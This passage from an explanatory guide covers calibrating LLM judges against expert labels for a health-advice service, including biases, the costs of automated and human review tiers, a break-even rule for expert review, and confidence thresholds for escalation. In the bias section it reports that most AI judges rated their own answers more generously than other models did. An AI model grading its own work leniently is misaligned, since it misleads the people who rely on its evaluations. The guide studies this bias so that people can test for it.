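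Agreement among the experts varied almost as widely, from 0.11 to 0.84, and the judge tended to do well on the dimensions where the experts agreed with each other. They agreed well on visible behaviour, such as whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings (0.29).

A low score may come from a problem with the rubric rather than the judge, so it makes sense to measure agreement between the experts first. The health service might replace "Is the answer responsible?" with "Does the answer say when to see a doctor?"

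The baseline for the judge's score also matters. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612 when deciding whether answers were correct. An individual physician agreed more closely with the majority of the other nine, at 0.709, because a majority's verdict varies less than one person's. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority at 0.694. The fair comparison is with 0.709, which puts the judge just behind the physicians, whereas comparing it with 0.612 would make it seem to outperform them. The weakest of the nine LLM judges scored 0.327.

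An automated judge is often more reliable when it can compare an answer with a correct one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to check data analysis results against reference answers. In a blind audit, people agreed with 93.1% of the model's verdicts (kappa 0.86).

Choosing the better of two research ideas is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Another human researcher would match it an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model in the original test was about 10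 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But there is little sign that a model that does better on general tests is automatically a better judge.

The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 also did little work on each pair.

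| What the judge assessed | Source | Judge against people | People against one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers compared with a reference | Han and colleagues | κ up to 0.81 | κ 0.80 |
| German clinical answers | Philipp and colleagues | κ 0.33 to 0.69 | κ 0.71, one physician against the rest |
| German law solutions, pass or fail | Nagl and colleagues | κ 0.60 | Grades 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale |
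| Empathic communication | Kumar and colleagues | Weighted κ 0.17 to 0.86 | Weighted κ 0.11 to 0.84 |
| Choice between safety proposals | Baig and colleagues | 60% at best | 77% (estimate) |

These figures come from different measures, base rates and generations of models, so they give only a rough idea of which tasks are hard. They can't replace a test on the service's own answers.

### Biases to test for

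A judge's errors matter more if they consistently favour one kind of answer. The clearest recent evidence of such bias is for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output generously. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with those given by models from other families. Four of the five judges rated their own answers more generously, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while the fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4.4 points harsher. In five of six comparisons, judges were also more generous to another model from their own family.

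Part of this gap could be general leniency, since a judge that grades all answers too leniently would do the same with its own. To separate leniency from self-preference, a service can have the judge grade answers from several model families and compare its grades with the experts' labels. If the judge misses more defects in answers from its own family, even when the defects are equally hard to detect, self-preference is the likely reason.

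Automated judges can differ in how lenient they are. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* had three current models decide whether answers contained a refusal, a warning or advice to be careful. GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 48.8% of the answers, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 26.2%. The researchers had predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of answers, but GPT and Claude agreed on only 77%. If a service replaced one of these judges with another, its flag rate could change sharply even if its answers stayed the same.

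Position bias means that the order of the material affects the verdict. It is most obvious when a judge chooses between two answers, but it can also arise when a judge compares one answer with a reference. Han and colleagues address this by running each judge twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, and averaging the scores. A service that does the same should also record how often the verdict changes, because the average hides those changes.

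Judges may also favour long answers. Nagl and colleagues found that some solutions from the strongest models ran to more than 2,000 words but earned no more than half marks for depth and for applying the law to the facts. A judge with a detailed rubric can apparently mark down padding. But the judge gave those marks itself, so they don't show whether it was strict enough. For a more direct test, a pharmacist could add harmless sentences to some defective answers and check whether the judge still flags them.

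### When the experts are wrong

All of these tests treat the experts' labels as correct, but those labels are sometimes wrong. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found a few errors in the problem statements and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. People checked and confirmed the errors.

The same kind of check can be part of building an answer key. When Xu and colleagues made their data-analysis benchmark, they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work through tasks that experts had already reviewed. Where Codex's answers didn't match the reference answers, the team checked by hand for ambiguous wording and errors in the reference code, and discarded the tasks they couldn't repair.

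So an expert's label should be open to question when the judge disagrees with it, but the judge alone shouldn't be able to overturn it. The Olympiad paper cites the errors as a reason to have a domain expert oversee the evaluation.

When a label in the health service is disputed, the first step is to look for evidence that would settle it. The syrup's official product information, for example, gives its strength, so no vote is needed. If no such evidence exists, a third expert should read the answer and the arguments on both sides without knowing which side is the judge's.

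Discussion can also help, because some disagreements are mistakes. Baig and colleagues had researchers rate proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. Some had disagreed because one person misread a proposal. Agreement rose from an estimated 53% before the discussion to 68% afterwards, though the later figure counts only preferences about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

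That last condition is fine for building a benchmark but risky for a service. If a service tests its judge only on cases where experts are confident, the test will be easier than the judge's actual work. It is better to keep the difficult cases and report them separately. In the German clinical study, another physician rated 2,770 answers on which the first two had not produced a majority, which settled 92% of them. In the end, 2% of all answers in the study had no agreed label.

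A service should also recheck some of the cases on which the judge and the expert agree, because both can miss the same defect. Suppose the 1,000 answers on dosing, pregnancy and emergencies contain 50 defects. The pharmacist who labels them misses 5, and the judge misses 10, including 4 of those 5. The judge's true catch rate is 80% (40 of 50), but its measured rate against the pharmacist's labels is 87% (39 of 45). Rechecking only the disagreements would recover the one defect that the judge flagged and the pharmacist missed. The measured rate would still be 87% (40 of 46), and the other four defects would stay in the calibration set as sound answers.

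When a label changes, the team should record the reason and recalculate the results for every judge it has tested on that set. Otherwise a new judge could seem better than the old one just because it was scored against corrected labels.

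## What each tier costs and when an expert is worth paying for

Once a service knows how many defects its judge and its experts catch, it also needs to know the price of a review and the harm a defect would do to decide which answers an expert should read. In the running example, the judge costs $0.02 per answer and the expert costs $20. Both prices are realistic for late 2026, though some specialists charge several times as much.

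### The price of a check

Fixed rules take time to write but cost almost nothing to run. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had a language model write 80 small grading programs, kept the best, fewer than 20, and combined their votes on which of two answers people would prefer. The programs were right 78.1% of the time on average, against 85.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, but they had no charge per answer. Sending only the doubtful pairs to a small LLM judge was more accurate than using that judge alone, and more than twice as fast. But the programs score features such as coherence and staying on topic, so they would probably give the fever syrup answer a high score.

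AI companies charge for a judge call by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Suppose the judge reads 4,000 tokens of rubric, question and answer, and writes 1,000 tokens of critique and verdict. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the call costs $0.008 + $0.010, or $0.018. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. The call would cost $0.0009 with each company's smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. It would cost $0.072 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.09 with GPT-6 Astra.

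The bill depends on how the service uses the model. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* counts a model's reasoning as output. If Gemini 4 Neon wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the call would cost $0.087 instead of $0.027. Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait, which suits measurement but not a check that must finish before the user gets an answer. It also gives a large discount on text that the model has recently processed. If 3,000 of the 4,000 input tokens are the same rubric every time, the cost of the Sonnet call falls to about $0.012.

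Web search is probably worth paying for, because it would let the judge look up the strength of the syrup. A search costs 1 cent, and an average page adds about 2,500 tokens, or half a cent on Sonnet. That raises the total from 1.8 cents to 3.3.

A panel of Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon would cost $0.063. That is cheap, but because of the shared errors described earlier, three judges give much less than three independent opinions. Letting the judges discuss their scores may not help. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared single judges with groups of models that discussed each summary of a patient's records. The best group cost more than the best single judge and agreed slightly less with clinicians (an intraclass correlation of 0.768 against 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the single judge noticed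 an event out of sequence and gave the summary's organisation a 3, as the clinicians had. The two agents that discussed the summary both gave it a 5, and the agent in charge accepted their score.

Another way to spend the money is to ask one judge several times, since its score for the same answer can change from call to call. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) starts with a few calls per answer, then adds more for the answers whose scores vary most. It needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. Repetition only averages out noise, so it wouldn't help with the syrup.

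The price of human review varies much more. Saha and colleagues use $5 as the cost of one human judgment, which is plausible for an annotator with no specialist training. For work in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that median advertised rates on 4 December 2026 ran from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists. The $20 review in the running example buys ten minutes at $120 an hour, while ten minutes with an oncologist at $500 an hour would cost $83. Advertised pay also excludes any fees the platform charges.

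| Tier | Cost per answer | Cost for 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Small LLM judge | $0.0009 | $90 |
| Mid-priced LLM judge | $0.018 | $1,800 |
| Most expensive LLM judges | $0.07 to $0.09 | $7,200 to $9,000 |
| Panel of three mid-priced judges | $0.063 | $6,300 |
| General annotator | $5 | $500,000 |
| One specialist, ten minutes | $20 to $83 | $2.0 to $8.3 million |
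| Two specialists, with a third for one case in ten | $42 to $175 | $4.2 to $17.5 million |

The largest increase in cost comes between the last automated tier and the first tier with a human reviewer. The choice of judge model therefore usually affects a service's budget less than the amount of human review does.

Ten minutes is a realistic reading time, since the clinicians in the study by Croxford and colleagues averaged about that long per summary, using a form with nine criteria. GPT-o3-mini took 22 seconds, 96% less, and cost about 5 cents. But the agreement of 0.818 came from the median of seven runs, so reproducing it would cost about 35 cents a summary, which is still very little compared with the cost of ten minutes of a doctor's time.

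More seriously, the 96% applies only to summaries that no clinician reads. In a tiered review, people still read whatever the judge escalates, so the saving depends on how much it escalates. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a software engineering study by Ahmed and colleagues that used the model's confidence to decide which samples people should label. In that study, models could replace only 9–33% of the manual labelling effort without significantly changing agreement.

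### What the price list leaves out

Writing the rubric costs money. If an expert spends 15 minutes on each of 30 example critiques, the cost is $900 at $120 an hour. Adding a criterion later also costs money, because the judge has to regrade old answers before anyone can compare results across months. Regrading one month of the service's answers would cost $2,000, although a sample would often be enough.

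Calibration labels usually cost far more than the rubric. Unell and colleagues calculate the cost of labels by multiplying their number by the time each takes and the hourly rate. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour, one label costs about $42.

Metric Match is meant to reduce the number of human labels needed. Several models first grade every answer. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the LLM judge agrees with the other models about as much as it does on the full set. People label only that subset. In a medical example, 25 labels chosen this way estimated the judge's agreement with people as accurately as 50 random ones, which saved $1,041.67.

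A sceptical manager might hesitate to budget for that saving, and the paper's results support this caution. When Unell and colleagues averaged the error over 40 trials, their method beat random selection in 84% of comparisons. In a single trial it did so only 54% of the time, which is the more relevant figure because a service runs the exercise once. The method also estimates correlations rather than the catch rate that the health service needs.

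For the health service, finding defects is the expensive part. A random sample of symptom and medicine answers would need about 5,000 cases to include 100 defective ones, and having two experts label them would cost $200,000. A set of 300 answers with 100 planted defects would cost $12,000 to label twice. If the experts disagree on one case in ten, a third opinion adds $600, and more if all three need to meet. Labels for the top class can be much cheaper, because an expert who has to read an answer anyway can also label it, as long as they do so before seeing the judge's verdict.

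The service pays for the rubric and the labels whether its experts read ten answers that month or ten thousand, so neither adds to the cost of reviewing one more answer. These costs matter when the service decides whether to build a judge.

### The rule

Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being defective, and a defective answer would do harm *L* if the service accepted it. An expert review costs *c* and catches a share *r* of defects.

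If the service accepts the answer unread, the expected harm is *pL*. If an expert reads it, the service pays *c*, and the expected harm falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, because the expert misses some defects. The review is worth paying for when

c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c

The left side is the harm that a review prevents on average. Dividing by *rL* gives the break-even chance of a defect, *c*/(*rL*). For general information, this chance is 20/(0.9 × 50), or 44%. It is 2.2% for symptoms and medicines, and 0.11% for dosing, pregnancy and emergencies.

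Research on automated handover uses a similar rule. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that passes questions from a small model to a large one and then, if doubt remains, to a human expert. The system minimises the sum of the chance of an uncorrected error, a weighted running cost, and a penalty for each case it hands over. The paper traces the idea of letting a machine abstain to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

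Their formula counts every error equally, which works for exam questions. If we ignore the running cost and assume that the human is always right, a case goes to the human when the chance of an error exceeds the penalty. The penalty therefore corresponds to *c*/(*rL*), and the health service would need three penalties, ranging from 0.44 to 0.0011. A single penalty would either send the experts too many general answers or let dosing errors through.

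### From a verdict to a probability

The judge gives a verdict, but the rule needs a probability. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, using the base rate *b*, the judge's catch rate *s* and its false alarm rate *f*:

p after a flag = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

p after a pass = b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

Of the 9,000 answers on symptoms and medicines, 180 are defective and 8,820 are sound. The judge flags 585 answers, of which 144 (24.6%) are defective and 441 are sound. Of the 8,415 answers it passes, 36 (0.43%) are defective.

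| Kind of answer | Break-even chance | Chance of a defect after a pass | Chance of a defect after a flag | What experts should read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 44% | 0.21% | 13.9% | Nothing |
| Symptoms and medicines | 2.2% | 0.43% | 24.6% | The 585 flagged answers |
| Dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | 0.11% | 1.10% | 45.7% | All 1,000 answers |

In the top class, even an answer that the judge has passed is about ten times as likely to be defective as the break-even level at which a review pays for itself. This supports the fixed floor that the service had already set for other reasons.

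The judge's verdict changes what the experts read only in the middle class. A verdict can matter only when the break-even chance of a defect lies between the chance after a pass and the chance after a flag. Otherwise, the service would do the same thing whatever the verdict. This is worth checking before spending months improving a judge, because a better judge may not change any decisions.

### A month's costs

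Each total below adds the cost of the judge, the cost of the experts and the harm from the defects that still reach users.

| Policy | Judge | Experts | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $0 | $1,225,000 | $1,225,000 |
| Experts read everything | $0 | $2,000,000 | $122,500 | $2,122,500 |
| Experts read flagged answers only | $2,000 | $116,950 | $343,000 | $461,950 |
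| Experts read the top class only, without a judge | $0 | $20,000 | $325,000 | $345,000 |
| The rule | $2,000 | $31,700 | $195,400 | $229,100 |

Having experts read everything costs more than having no review, mostly because of the general answers. It would also take about 100 full-time experts.

Sorting answers by stakes without an AI judge works better than having experts read only what the judge flags, which is the policy many teams would think of first. Under that flag-only policy, expert review of flagged general answers costs $103,500 and prevents $32,400 of harm, while the dosing, pregnancy and emergency defects that the judge or the expert misses do $280,000 of harm.

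The rule combines the two. It saves $115,900 a month more than reading only the top class, all of it in the middle class, where the judge's work costs $180. Compared with the best option for that class without a judge, each graded answer saves about $13, so the $12,000 calibration set would pay for itself after roughly 900 answers. A use with 20 answers a month might never reach that number, and its owner would do better to have an expert read them all or accept the risk.

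The judge costs $1,800 a month on general information and doesn't change what the experts do. The service could use its flags more cheaply by automatically replacing each flagged answer with a link to an expert-approved page. That would stop 720 defective answers, which would have done $36,000 of harm, but would also withhold 4,455 sound ones. This is worthwhile if a user who gets the standard page instead of a sound answer loses less than about $8.

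Another option is a $5 general annotator. A flagged general answer carries $6.96 of expected harm, so the annotator would have to catch at least 72% of defects to be worth the fee, and someone without medical training probably wouldn't catch that many.

The totals leave out set-up costs and random audits. They also treat the review itself as harmless, and it isn't always.

The largest omission is delay. Reviewing a top-class answer that has passed costs $20 and prevents $197 of harm on average, so if making the user wait does more than $177 of harm, the service should send the answer without review. An hour's wait is an inconvenience for someone asking about morning sickness, but someone describing an overdose can't wait until a pharmacist starts work in the morning. The service could immediately send a fixed message with the emergency number and hold only the detailed answer for review.

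False alarms cost less here. Of the $11,700 that the service spends on reviewing flagged answers in the middle class, $8,820 goes on sound answers. The 24.6% already includes that expense, so it doesn't need to be counted again. Experts raise false alarms too. If they wrongly reject 2% of the sound answers in the top class, 19 users a month lose a good answer. Where rejection does real damage, as with a refused prescription, its expected cost belongs on the right-hand side of the rule, next to *c*.

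### If the numbers are wrong

The 80% catch rate came from a calibration set and might be too high, for several reasons given in earlier sections. Suppose the judge really catches 50%.

| Kind of answer | Break-even chance | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 44% | 0.53% | 9.2% |
| Symptoms and medicines | 2.2% | 1.06% | 16.9% |
| Dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | 0.11% | 2.70% | 34.5% |

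Every number in the last two columns has changed, but none has crossed its break-even chance, so the experts should read the same groups as before. A service still using the 80% figure would make no wrong choices because of it.

With the worse judge, the rule's total cost rises from $229,100 to $276,620 because more defects in the middle class get through. The total for reading only flagged answers rises more, from $461,950 to $785,920, because that policy, unlike the rule, relies on the judge in the class where a miss does the most harm.

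The judge would need to catch 98% of defects, with the same false alarm rate, before experts could stop reading the dosing answers it passes. To show that with 95% confidence, it would have to catch about 150 defects in a row, and the service would need about three months of top-class answers to collect that many. A strong model with a good product table could meet this standard, but it is much stricter than agreeing with experts about as well as they agree with each other.

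Experts may also catch fewer of the defects that the judge misses. This barely matters for top-class answers that the judge has passed, because experts would only have to catch about 9% of the remaining defects to justify their fee.

The price of experts also matters little within the range that real services pay. At $83 a review, the oncologist's rate, experts should still read all the top-class answers and the flagged middle-class ones. If a review cost more than $197, the first group to drop would be the top-class answers that passed the automated check.

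Each harm figure, *L*, is an average over all the defects in a class. If the judge mostly misses the serious ones, the defects left among the passed answers will do more harm than average, and reviewing those answers will be worth more than the table suggests. For each defect they find, experts should record how serious it was and whether the judge had passed the answer.

### When nobody can price the harm

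Many people will object that the whole calculation depends on an invented number. Nobody at the service knows the dollar value of half a dose of fever syrup, and some of its doctors may refuse to discuss it.

The service can rearrange the rule to find the harm at which a review starts to pay for itself, which is *c*/(*pr*). For an answer in the top class that the judge has passed, that is 20/(0.01096 × 0.9), or about $2,000. The service then only has to decide whether an average missed defect in a dosing, pregnancy or emergency answer is worse than losing $2,000.

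| Kind of answer | Harm assumed in the example | Harm at which reading a flagged answer pays | Harm at which reading a passed answer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | $50 | $160 | $10,500 |
| Symptoms and medicines | $1,000 | $90 | $5,200 |
| Dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | $20,000 | $49 | $2,000 |

The average includes harmless defects, and it helps to tell doctors this when asking them the question. If only one missed defect in twenty hurts anybody, preventing one injury costs about $40,000, which few people would hesitate to pay to spare a child a serious injury.

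This approach also shows which estimates are worth improving. The service's guess for the top class could be ten times too high without changing the decision. But if the $50 guess for general information is about three times too low, the flagged answers become worth reading, which would add $103,500 a month to the expert bill. So the team should spend its time finding out what happens to people who get a wrong answer about diet or vaccination schedules rather than refining its estimate of the cost of a death.

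Some disagreements will remain. For example, two doctors may differ on whether a passed answer about symptoms could do $5,200 of harm on average. But they now disagree about a specific threshold for a specific group of answers, and they can look at some past cases.

### When expert hours run out

The rule assumes that the service can buy as many reviews as it wants at $20 each, but in practice it has a few pharmacists with little spare time. The rule requires 1,585 reviews a month, which would take about 264 hours at ten minutes each. Suppose the service has only 100 hours of pharmacist time a month.

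It should then rank the cases by how much harm an hour of expert review would prevent, and work down the list until the hours run out.

| Group | Answers | Harm prevented per review | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | 88 | $8,229 | $49,400 |
| Flagged, symptoms and medicines | 585 | $222 | $1,330 |
| Passed, dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | 912 | $197 | $1,180 |
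| Flagged, general information | 5,175 | $6.26 | $38 |
| Passed, symptoms and medicines | 8,415 | $3.85 | $23 |
| Passed, general information | 84,825 | $0.10 | $0.57 |

At $120 an hour, the rule selects the first three groups. In 100 hours, the experts can do 600 reviews. They would read all 88 flagged answers in the top class and about 512 of the flagged answers on symptoms and medicines, but none of the dosing answers that the judge had passed.

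The service should be wary of that last result, because the second and third groups are so close that a small error in the judge's catch rate would swap them. If the rate were 50% instead of 80%, a passed top-class answer would be worth far more to review than a flagged middle-class one. If the 80% is right, giving the top class priority would prevent about $12,000 less harm a month, out of roughly $834,000. That seems a reasonable price for protection against a bad calibration set.

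Review times can also change which answers should be reviewed first. If a pharmacist can check a dose against a product table in five minutes but needs fifteen for a long answer about chest pain, an hour spent on passed dosing answers prevents about $2,370 of harm, while an hour on flagged symptom answers prevents only $890. Sorting the queue by harm per case ignores review time, so the service needs to record how long each kind of review takes.

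The cap also raises the cost of every other use of expert time. Labelling 300 calibration cases twice takes 100 hours, the whole month's supply. Spread over a year, the labelling would displace about 50 reviews a month from the bottom of the list. Those reviews would have prevented about $133,000 of harm in total, compared with the $12,000 invoiced for the labelling. The manager can use the same reasoning at the next budget meeting to show that the 101st hour of pharmacist time would cost $120 and prevent about $1,330 of harm.

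## Setting the confidence level below which the judge hands over

So far the health service's judge has only flagged or passed cases. Most judges can also produce a confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely the verdict is to match an expert's. The service can then set a threshold, accept the verdicts that score above it, and send the cases that score below it to a more expensive tier.

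A good confidence score would save money in the middle class of answers, those on symptoms and medicines. Each month the judge passes 8,415 of these answers, and only 36 are defective, too few to justify reading all 8,415. Suppose the 500 passes with the lowest confidence contained 18 of the 36. Then 3.6% of those 500 would be defective, above the 2.2% at which a review pays for itself. Reading them would cost $10,000 and prevent $16,200 of harm. If the score were no better than chance, the 500 would contain about two defective answers, and the same $10,000 would prevent less than $2,000 of harm.

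A score would change little in the other two classes. Experts already read every answer in the top class, and a general answer isn't worth their time unless it has at least a 44% chance of being defective.

### Signals of doubt

The easiest signal to collect is the probability the judge assigns to its verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so software can record how likely "pass" was when the judge wrote it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains that this number tends to be too high because it reflects the model's confidence after it has committed itself. A judge that has just written three sentences defending an answer will rarely follow them with "flag". In that study's test on 490 pairs of answers, most of the probabilities were above 80% or below 20%. When the judge gave one answer an average 3% chance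 of being the better one, that answer was better 31% of the time.

The service can also ask the judge how confident it is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of 5. One likely reason is that developers often grade models as either right or wrong, which rewards guessing over admitting doubt. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges such as GPT-4o clustered at 90–100% confidence while their accuracy was well below that. Using a newer model doesn't reliably fix the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate one was not the one whose stated confidence best matched how often it was right.

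Overconfidence matters less for setting a threshold, though, than whether wrong verdicts get lower confidence scores than right ones. If every score runs 20 points too high, the service can raise the threshold, but no threshold will separate right verdicts from wrong ones if both get the same scores.

A judge's stated confidence does badly at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared signals from four open models that judged which of two answers people preferred. With Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right verdict than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The probability the model assigned to its verdict was higher for the right one 66% of the time, even though it was off by about 24 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for stated confidence. Across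 all four models and three datasets, stated confidence did no better than about 50% on this comparison.

Another signal is whether the judge gives the same verdict when asked again, perhaps with the material in a different order. Changing the order is more informative than plain repetition because it can expose position bias. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) is a report from a company that sells predictions of which web page design will win a test. It found that 16 votes from the company's panel carried about as much information as two independent ones. When the panel was unanimous, a second run gave the same verdict in all 31 cases, but on a small held-out set its unanimous verdicts did slightly worse than chance.

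Disagreement between different judges is a good reason to escalate, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because judges share many errors. Some disagreements can go to a stronger judge instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a test of a cheap commercial judge, reports that the judge disagreed with GPT-6 on 69 benchmark items and that people sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them. A stronger judge could therefore have settled most of those disagreements.

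Finally, the input may be unfamiliar because it involves a new medicine, uses a language the calibration set didn't include, or leaves something out. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studied software that silences false alarms in intensive care. The error rate was 7.5% when the monitor had no usable pulse signal and 2.9% when all the signals were present. The software could detect a missing pulse signal, but adding that information to its score didn't improve the results. Never silencing an alarm without a pulse signal would be simple and take little effort. A health service could likewise escalate every question about a medicine that isn't in its product table, whatever the judge's confidence.

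*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable. A threshold of 0.9 on the verdict's probability does not correspond to any fixed level of stated confidence, so a service that switches signals has to set the threshold again.

### Trust or Escalate

Much of the later work on thresholds builds on *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. The paper's judges also chose which of two answers people would prefer. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method finds a threshold that meets it with a stated level of confidence.

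Jung and colleagues first compute a better score for the judge's confidence, using a method they call simulated annotators. They show the judge five examples of one person's preferences and record the probability it gives each answer. They repeat this with examples from four other people and average the five results. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average falls towards 50% and the case counts as doubtful.

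With GPT-4 Turbo judging summaries, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.6 percentage points to 3.9. When the researchers replaced the people's preferences with random ones, the gap still fell to 7.9 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from simulating particular people. A service could do this averaging without collecting anyone's individual preferences.

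The next step uses a calibration set. For a given threshold, the method takes the *n* cases that score above it and counts the *k* on which the judge disagreed with people. The observed error rate, *k*/*n*, could be low by luck. The method therefore calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate *R* that would still produce *k* or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ:

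R⁺ = max { R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ }

Here Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of errors in *n* cases if each has a chance *R* of being wrong, and δ is how much risk of a misleading result the user will accept, usually 10%. Suppose 200 cases score above the threshold and the judge is wrong on 12 of them. The observed rate is 6% and the bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold meets a 10% limit on the error rate. With 16 errors the observed rate is 8%, still below the limit, but the bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails.

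The method starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step. It stops as soon as the bound exceeds the limit, then uses the last threshold that passed. If it instead tried a hundred thresholds and kept the passing one that let the judge decide the most cases, it would be more likely to choose a bad threshold that had passed by chance.

The same procedure extends to a cascade, in which a cheap judge goes first and hands doubtful cases to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues set each judge's threshold using only the calibration cases that the earlier judges handed over, because it will receive only cases like those. With three judges, each gets a third of δ. The cascade's error rate is an average of the judges' rates, weighted by how many cases each decides, so it stays within the limit if every judge's rate does.

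They tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 calibration cases. They split the data at random 1,000 times and counted how often the accepted verdicts met the target. Coverage is the share of cases the judges decided themselves.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
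| GPT-4 decides when its own confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold based on the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The methods in the last two rows decided a similar share of cases, but the one without a safety margin missed the target in more than half the runs. The margin seems well worth two points of coverage, though the comparison isn't perfect because the third row used only GPT-4.

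These judges are long superseded, and a current model might decide far more than 55.7% of the same cases, because the method works with any judge but coverage depends on how good the judge is. Coverage also determines how much expert review costs. If the health service's judge handed over the remaining 44.3% of its 100,000 answers, reading them would cost $886,000 a month.

In a test on chatbot answers, computing the confidence score from five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but made the cascade more than four times as expensive to run. The increase could still be worthwhile where the next tier is a $20 expert review, since the extra calls cost cents.

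### What a stricter target costs

If the judge makes no errors on the *n* cases above the threshold, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). At 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), 45 cases without an error are enough to support an error rate below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 230 cases, and each error the judge makes increases the number needed for either target.

| Disagreements seen | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
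|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 105 | 531 |

Only cases that score above the threshold are counted. If half of a random sample scores above it, the service has to label about 460 cases to get 230.

The health service should limit the share of defects among the answers that the judge passes with high confidence, using the break-even chances from the previous section as the limits. A target of 90% agreement would not be enough for the top class, because the judge that passes everything would meet it.

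| Kind of answer | Highest acceptable share of defects | Clean cases needed | Cost with two experts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 44% | 4 | $160 |
| Symptoms and medicines | 2.2% | 103 | $4,120 |
| Dosing, pregnancy and emergencies | 0.11% | About 2,070 | About $83,000 |

The service can afford the labels for the middle class. In the top class, the labels are expensive and the service might still fail the test. If the judge's most confident passes had a true defect rate of 0.05%, less than half the limit, a sample of 2,070 would still contain at least one defect about 65% of the time, and the service would then need a larger sample. This is another reason to keep the fixed floor in the top class.

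### Three methods from 2026

SCOPE, published in February and presented at ICML, improves the confidence score by having the judge compare the same two answers in both orders and averaging the results. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so the case counts as doubtful.

With a 10% error limit, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%. In the best case, the method accepted 2.4 times as many verdicts as a threshold tuned on the observed error rate. Under strict limits, however, the judges decided very few cases. On one of the harder datasets, a 5% limit let Qwen2.5-7B decide 1.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B 7.2%. These are older open models, and a stronger judge should do better.

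SCOPE also needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. If the judge makes no errors, 20 labelled cases satisfy SCOPE's rule for a 5% error limit, while Trust or Escalate needs 45. But SCOPE controls the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. A service draws only one, and the threshold set from it could easily allow an error rate above 5%. For high stakes, Trust or Escalate's stricter guarantee is the better choice.

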